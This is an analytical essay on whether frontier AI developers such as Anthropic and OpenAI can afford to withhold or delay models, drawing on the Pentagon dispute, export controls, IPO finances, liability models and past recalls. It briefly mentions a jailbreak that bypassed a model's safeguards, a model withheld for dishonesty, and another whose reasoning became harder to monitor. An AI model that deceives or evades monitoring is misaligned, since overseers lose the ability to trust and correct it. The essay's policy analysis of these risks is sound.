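OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the agreement's main clauses. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Where no such requirement exists, that clause does not forbid the models from directing these weapons. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that did not depend on the Pentagon's own rules.

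OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic and better means of enforcing them. Its models run only in the cloud, not on the weapons themselves, OpenAI operates its own safety filters, and its engineers with security clearance stay involved. It also says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. Technical controls can be stronger than contract terms, but only if OpenAI is willing to use them against an important customer.

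On 2 March OpenAI added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Four days earlier, Amodei had described the gap that this clause addresses. Anthropic's refusal and the publicity around it may therefore have led to stricter terms for the rival that replaced it. The benefit was modest, but in most cases where a rival replaced a company, there was no such benefit.

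OpenAI also reported that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If that is right, Anthropic's prohibition would have prevented little, and the Pentagon would have given up little by accepting it. This suggests that officials objected mainly to a supplier setting limits on the military.

### Where the dispute stands

The government had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors.

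On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

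The appeals court majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised, and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to keep control of their models so that they can restrict them in an emergency, but the majority treated that control as a reason for a customer to distrust its supplier. If the ruling stands, a developer that keeps the power to pull its models may lose government business as a result.

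### Models withdrawn by order

A US government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with tighter restrictions. The ban included foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company switched off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

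Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter did not explain the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The demonstration it reviewed had identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which Anthropic said other models on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new launches. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the order did little to protect anyone. But this is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it disclosed.

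Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it followed a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against hacking and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reported. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

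The models were unavailable for 19 days. If Fable 5 would have raised Anthropic's sales by 20%, the withdrawal cost the company 1% of a year's revenue, more than OpenAI probably lost by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic had no choice, so the loss is not evidence of restraint, but the episode does show that a leading developer can take its best model away from all its customers in an evening. This would have been harder if the model had been on sale for a year instead of three days, because many more businesses would have depended on it.

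### GPT-5.6 and a request that was hard to refuse

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, following a request rather than an order from the Trump administration. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had raised concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. The administration would approve customers case by case.

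Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. The company planned a general release within weeks and said it did not want such limits to become the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

This was voluntary in roughly the same sense as a negotiated recall, except that OpenAI could not expect to keep selling for another year if it refused, because the Commerce Department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models on the day Anthropic received the department's letter.

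### The five tests

| | Cost | Freedom of choice | Timing | Duration | Effect on the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Almost none | High, though users were complaining | Within days of launch | Permanent for that version | Removed the worst of the flattery |
| Character.AI's ban | Unknown | Limited by lawsuits and lawmakers | After lawsuits over deaths | No end date announced | Protects only teenagers the company can identify |
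| Anthropic and the Pentagon | Perhaps 1–8% of annual sales | High, against government pressure to sell | Before any known harm | Nine months so far | Small, because OpenAI took the work, with some limits |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Perhaps 1% of annual sales | None | Before any known harm | 19 days | Disputed |
| GPT-5.6 | Delayed sales | Low | Before general release | Planned to last weeks | Unknown |

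Anthropic's refusal would deserve less credit if Amodei had thought the government was bluffing. He called its threats contradictory and said he hoped officials would reconsider, so he may have expected to keep the contract on his own terms. But Anthropic kept both prohibitions and went to court even after Hegseth had carried out the threat, when it knew what its position would cost. That is better evidence that it was willing to lose money than the original refusal was.

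## Do the conditions that produced restraint hold at frontier AI developers?

The conditions that produced restraint at older companies mostly hold at frontier AI developers for delays of a few weeks, but mostly don't for delays of a year or more. A firm finds it easier to give up a dangerous product if other income covers the loss, it can win the sales back later, and rivals won't sell an equally dangerous one. It also helps if the harm would fall on the firm itself, someone inside has the power to stop a launch, and outsiders press for caution.

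### Other income covers the loss

Burke thought the Tylenol recall would have been much tougher for a separate Tylenol company. OpenAI and Anthropic are in nearly that position, since almost all their revenue comes from their AI models. Google, Microsoft and Meta are more like Johnson & Johnson, because they have other large businesses. According to their annual reports, Google's parent Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, Meta made about $62 billion, and Microsoft about $100 billion in the year to June 2025. Any of them could leave a frontier model unsold for a year and still make a large profit.

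Anthropic had to publish its finances before it listed its shares on the stock market on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the registration statement and press reports on the company's results. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating profit of about $1.8 billion, a margin of 11%. If the company lost 11% of its revenue by withholding a model and could not cut its costs, that profit would disappear.

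Many of Anthropic's costs would be hard to cut. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, nearly 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic can pay for that only if sales keep growing fast.

Anthropic has plenty of cash to cover a shorter loss. It had $131 billion on hand before its listing, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Losing a fifth of its revenue would cost $3.4 billion a quarter. The $131 billion would cover that for almost ten years if the company spent it on nothing else.

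Cash flow is a better guide than reported losses to how long a company can afford to wait, and Anthropic's was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. Reports that it is losing huge sums are therefore a little misleading here. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) put its 2025 loss at $42 billion and called the company nowhere near profitable. Mowshowitz explains that another reported loss, of $80 billion, arose when the company's rising value forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares.

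Having other income has not made the richer companies more cautious, though. OpenAI and Anthropic were the ones that held back GPT-2, the first Claude, Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. Google did hold back a chatbot in 2022, and its executives cited the risk to the company's reputation, CNBC reported that December. By then ChatGPT was very popular, and Google launched a competitor within about three months, even though it could still afford to wait.

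### The lost revenue comes back

Johnson & Johnson won back most of Tylenol's customers within a year. AI developers can also win customers back, because businesses can switch models quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, more slowly than before, and the company struggled relative to OpenAI. Mowshowitz blamed several unpopular Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, and expected growth to pick up in the fourth quarter. By mid-November Anthropic had a new model at the top of the rankings. If a developer can recover from releasing unpopular models, it can probably recover from releasing a good one seven weeks late.

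Losing the lead in research would be harder to reverse. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that the companies might be close to automating AI research and that each faced intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's registration statement to mean that automating AI research is the core of its business plan. The company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build better ones.

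A pause sets a developer further back if automation speeds up AI progress. Suppose two developers are level, each one's models double in capability every six months, and one of them pauses for six weeks. After the pause, its rival's models are 17% more capable. If automation shortens the doubling time to six weeks, the same pause leaves the rival's models twice as capable, a gap customers would notice far more.

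A developer that pauses training falls behind its competitors, which doesn't necessarily happen when it only cancels a launch. Developers can therefore expect to recover from a late launch, but they have much less reason to expect this after a long halt in research.

### Rivals will not sell the same danger

When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft cut back facial recognition, the police had other suppliers, as customers for frontier models do now. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and in early November 2026 it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174. Within a week or so it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that score. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead amounts to only about four months of progress.

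The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China and are some months behind the frontier, so a developer that restricts a model's release can keep the same abilities from the public only for a limited time.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that many other developers might have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without similar safeguards. Three months later, OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra, which it gave its highest rating for hacking ability. OpenAI did add safeguards, but if anything, Anthropic overestimated how long it would stay ahead.

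Competition with China makes developers even more reluctant to wait. In a policy paper about the AI race in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead so they can shape the rules for AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* summarises the paper's evidence. Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, was expected to supply only 4% as much computing capacity as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese developers remain close to the frontier, which Anthropic attributes partly to smuggled chips and to the use of American computing power through data centres abroad.

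*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that the safety measures people actually propose would affect the race by perhaps 1% or 2%. This estimate is a good answer to companies that cite China when they oppose testing and reporting rules. It is less useful to a single American developer considering a year's pause, because that developer would lose ground to its American rivals first. The essay points out that most people who want AI development to stop want a mutual pause that includes China.

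When a developer withholds a dangerous model, whether rivals' models pose the same danger depends on the kind of danger. If the concern is that criminals could use the model's hacking skill, a rival's model with the same skill is just as useful to them. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty, however, was a fault of that particular model. Customers who couldn't buy it kept using GPT-6 Astra or switched to Anthropic, and neither choice exposed them to the faulty model. A developer that refuses to sell a badly behaved model can therefore make its customers safer even if every rival keeps selling.

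### The harm would fall on the firm

Another Tylenol death would have exposed Johnson & Johnson to heavy damages and a serious loss of trust. Character.AI barred teenagers from open-ended chats after families sued over the deaths of young users, which suggests that liability can influence AI companies too. In both cases, everyone knew which product the victims had used. But if a hacker uses an AI model to write code that wipes a hospital's records, the hospital may never find out which model it was. Even if it did, it would have to prove that the developer should have prevented the attack.

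*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models firms that bear only part of the damage they cause. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may prove disastrous. After a disaster, some industries that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so it is best for industries to switch gradually, with the most dangerous uses last.

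Switching is worthwhile once

gain from using the new technology now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it

where μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then strike, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back. Society's loss includes all of the damage, but a firm counts only the part it will have to bear. That makes the right side smaller, so the firm switches too soon.

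How much too soon can be worked out from the numbers Acemoglu and Lensman use as an illustration. The two technologies start out equally good, and the new one improves by 2.6% a year against 2% for the old. There is a 20% chance that it is disastrous, λ is 5%, η is 50%, and people discount the future at 4% a year. Take an industry where the damage would be four times its output:

| Share of the damage that firms bear | When they switch, if there has been no disaster |
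|---|---|
| All of it (best for society) | After about 40 years |
| Half | After about 29 years |
| A quarter | After about 18 years |

The exact dates mean little, because the inputs are guesses and the economic model covers firms that adopt a technology, rather than developers that sell it. But a developer deciding when to release an AI model faces the same temptation. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that society should generally adopt a technology more slowly if it improves faster, because the damage it could do grows as its abilities do. When they raise the new technology's growth rate to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years instead of about 40. Competition between developers pushes toward faster adoption.

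Their ideal remedy is a tax on each use equal to the expected damage the firm would not bear. Because a government would rarely know enough to set such taxes, they also suggest banning the most dangerous uses until the technology has proved fairly safe.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) proposes that a regulator cap how much a firm can scale up a technology in a given period, and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. In the paper's model, the firm may know more than the regulator and may not account for all the harm, and such a cap gives the best worst-case result. A firm that privately learns of a danger can still go slower than the cap.

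Anthropic's stock-market listing gave it public shareholders, who can sue its managers. Firms announce fewer recalls when state law makes shareholder suits harder, and Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, which has no such law. Its shares had traded for barely two weeks by early December, so it is too soon to know how shareholders will use their power to sue.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the company's purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, so outsiders harmed by the company can't sue to enforce it.

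Anthropic has also been frank about the dangers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Shareholders would struggle to argue that Anthropic hid a risk of catastrophe that it had described before they bought shares.

Anthropic's directors have a duty to balance interests, which gives them a defence if shareholders complain that they gave up sales for safety. Few of the older companies had that protection. However, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could value the shares less because of the duty.

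Managers now also have a share price to watch. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed the first day at just over $97, as Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Tangermann put the company's value at over $1.3 trillion. If withholding a model lowered the share price by 1.87%, the average fall after a recall in the study by Bernon and colleagues, shareholders would lose about $24 billion in three days, which is more than Anthropic's quarterly revenue. The fall would not reduce the company's cash, but it would give executives and employees who own shares a personal reason to prefer a launch.

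Some harms are too large for any firm to pay for. Anthropic's filing warns that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Dario Amodei has worried about a swarm of AI agents that takes over much of the internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic is worth $1.3 trillion on paper, but its shares would collapse once people learned that its model was responsible, so the victims could not collect that much. Amodei also puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Nobody would be left to sue after extinction, so liability can't deter anyone from causing it.

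### Someone inside can stop a launch

Burke was the chairman, so he could order a recall that his colleagues opposed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that every AI developer should name the person who can stop a model's training or release, rather than only recommend a delay. It adds that until someone has used or tested this power, its existence is only a claim.

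OpenAI used that power when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. But a few weeks earlier it had released GPT-6 Astra, a more valuable model, despite staff warnings. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of the technical staff, who was "deeply worried" that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Micah Carroll, who worked on the risks of self-improving AI, called for companies to agree on shared limits to avoid a race to the bottom. Even the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved the problem well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. OpenAI announced about a day later that it was rolling the model out.

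OpenAI may have weighed these warnings properly and still thought the release was justified. Korbak and Carroll described a worrying trend, and neither is quoted as asking the company to withhold the model. But the episode suggests that staff concerns are more likely to stop a minor update than a flagship release.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look better suited to general good governance than to AI safety. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never used its directors to block a launch. The founders' control protects Anthropic from impatient shareholders, but it also means that restraint depends heavily on what those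 seven people want.

Several people who might have argued for restraint left in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the developers of "gambling with our lives", as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research at Anthropic, stayed, but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and acknowledged that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. Hubinger considered current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Amodei called for a slowdown a few days after Coxon resigned.

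David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. All three dispute this. Korbak says that talking to METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, was part of the job, but that the company objected to how it was done. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

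Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared. Either way, the researchers' colleagues may become more cautious about speaking up. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If so, OpenAI will hear fewer warnings like the ones that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio went further than the departing staff by urging safety-minded employees to leave the frontier developers. Resignations can draw public attention, as Coxon's did, and deprive a company of skilled people. But they also remove the employees most likely to object to the next launch. Bengio's advice makes sense mainly for people who have concluded that their objections no longer change anything.

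Outside evaluators could replace some of that internal pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from groups such as METR permanent access like that of employees, so they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the plan but think the comparison makes it look stronger than it is. Banks have no choice about paying their supervisors, who can move from asking questions to giving orders and can ultimately stop an activity. Anthropic's evaluators would have much better information than outsiders have now, but no power over a launch.

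Bank supervisors don't always use their powers either. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years before the bank collapsed in 2023 but never used its strongest powers.

### Outsiders press for caution

The protests of 2020 made it embarrassing to supply facial recognition to the police. AI developers face wider but less focused public concern. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Few people seem to act on this concern as customers, given that Anthropic's revenue grew by nearly half in one quarter.

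Three states have passed laws that address some of these concerns. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar requirements from January 2027. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic had supported all three laws, but that the risks now made binding rules necessary, with compulsory testing like that for aircraft.

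The state laws mainly require developers to disclose information, and the penalties are small. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Disclosure still strengthens the other sources of pressure, because customers, journalists and shareholders can't object to a danger they don't know about.

The federal government has pushed developers both toward and away from restraint. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to limit the release of another, but it also blacklisted Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Anthropic warns in its filing that the Pentagon dispute could significantly damage its reputation however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Another developer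 could reasonably conclude that it is safer to do what the government wants than to be cautious.

Federal pressure may change soon. Tangermann reported that lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Limiting data centres would slow AI development at every company that depends on them, though voters may care more about electricity bills than dangerous models.

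### Whether a developer can slow down alone

Most leaders of frontier AI companies say that restraint has to be collective. Amodei's essay sets out three steps. In the first, Anthropic will admit the embedded evaluators on its own. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need government support because some of that cooperation raises legal problems. The third is an agreement that includes authoritarian governments. Mowshowitz found the same position in the registration statement, which says Anthropic will admit evaluators but will not slow its progress alone.

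Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer that pauses while the others continue could lose years of work without making the world any safer. They also say that investors add to the pressure. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, many of them running years into the future. They see this capital as a bet on speed that will prevent the companies from slowing down.

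Anthropic has to pay this enormous sum for computing power whether it uses it to train a more capable model, serve existing customers or do safety research. The agreements therefore force the company to keep earning revenue, some of which can come from models it already sells. They would not have prevented a delay like the one for GPT-6.1 Astra, but they would make a pause of several years extremely hard, because older models would lose customers to better ones.

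In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei's company was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down. It was preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to police itself. An agreement that froze the developers' relative positions would suit the leader. But Sam Altman also supported the idea, even though OpenAI was behind by Karpf's account.

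A simple game with invented numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Two developers each choose whether to race or slow down. They earn $50 billion each if they make the same choice, but if only one slows down, $15 billion of its revenue goes to the other. The chance of a disaster is 10% if both race, 6% if one does, and 2% if neither does. L is the amount a disaster would cost the developer making the choice, in billions of dollars.

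| | Rival races | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer races | 50 − 10% of L | 65 − 6% of L |
| Developer slows down | 35 − 6% of L | 50 − 2% of L |

Whatever its rival does, a developer that slows down loses $15 billion and cuts the chance of a disaster by four percentage points. Slowing down is therefore worthwhile for it if L is above $375 billion. If L is $300 billion, both developers race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down, which is the trap Amodei describes. If L is $500 billion, each does better by slowing down even if the other does not.

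Rosenbacke and colleagues in effect assume that one developer's restraint doesn't reduce the danger at all, so slowing down alone is never worthwhile. This assumption is roughly right for hacking skills that rivals will match within months, but wrong for accidents in a developer's own laboratory, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI could have prevented without anyone else's agreement.

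A developer can also change how much it loses by showing restraint. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that customers, courts and regulators all give companies some reason to build safe products, but that competition can weaken those incentives. Cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, when they share the gains from success and the losses from a disaster, when a cooperating company loses little if its rival cheats, and when the rival gains little by cheating. In the game above, the $15 billion is both what the cooperating company loses and what its rival gains when the rival cheats. If customers refused to buy from a developer that skipped safety tests, that figure would shrink.

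Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly hope that hospitals and banks, which have to defend the decisions they make with AI, will prefer a developer that can show who checked the model. They concede that this will happen only if buyers, insurers and investors ask for this evidence, and that otherwise the first developer to behave well will end up worse off. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a commercial interest in companies taking their advice. So far there is little sign that careful developers win more business. Customers' complaints about Claude in the third quarter were about its quality.

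Their most practical idea addresses developers' fear of going first. Developers could sign a contract that lets an outside body stop dangerous training or releases. The contract would take effect only once an agreed number of companies had signed, so a signatory would risk little, since it would not be bound until its main rivals were.

The releases that developers withheld are the best evidence that some unilateral restraint is possible. OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra without asking Anthropic to cancel anything, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while its rivals kept selling. One company can also follow another's example, as when Altman committed OpenAI to admitting embedded evaluators soon after Amodei made the same commitment for Anthropic. But these steps cost the companies little or were brief. The companies' claim that they can't slow down alone is too strong when applied to delays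 of weeks or to addressing dangers in their own laboratories, but it is much more believable for a long pause in building more capable models.

The table compares the main cases with a frontier developer that is considering a delay of a year or more. In every completed case, someone inside the company could stop the product, but that follows from the choice of cases, since all of these companies did stop.

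| | Other income covered the loss | Revenue could come back | Rivals did not sell the same danger | Harm would fall on the firm | Someone inside could stop it | Outside pressure favoured caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tylenol recall, 1982 | Yes | Mostly | Not at first | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Tobacco at CVS, 2014 | Yes | Perhaps, through other business | No | No | Yes | Partly |
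| Facial recognition, 2020 | Yes | Little to recover | No | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Yes, from older models | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes, from other customers | Not so far | No | Slightly | Yes | No, the government wanted fewer limits |
| A frontier developer considering a long delay | Yes at Google, Microsoft and Meta; doubtful at OpenAI and Anthropic | Doubtful | Only if the fault is peculiar to its own model | Partly, and not for the largest harms | In principle, but untested on a flagship | Mixed |
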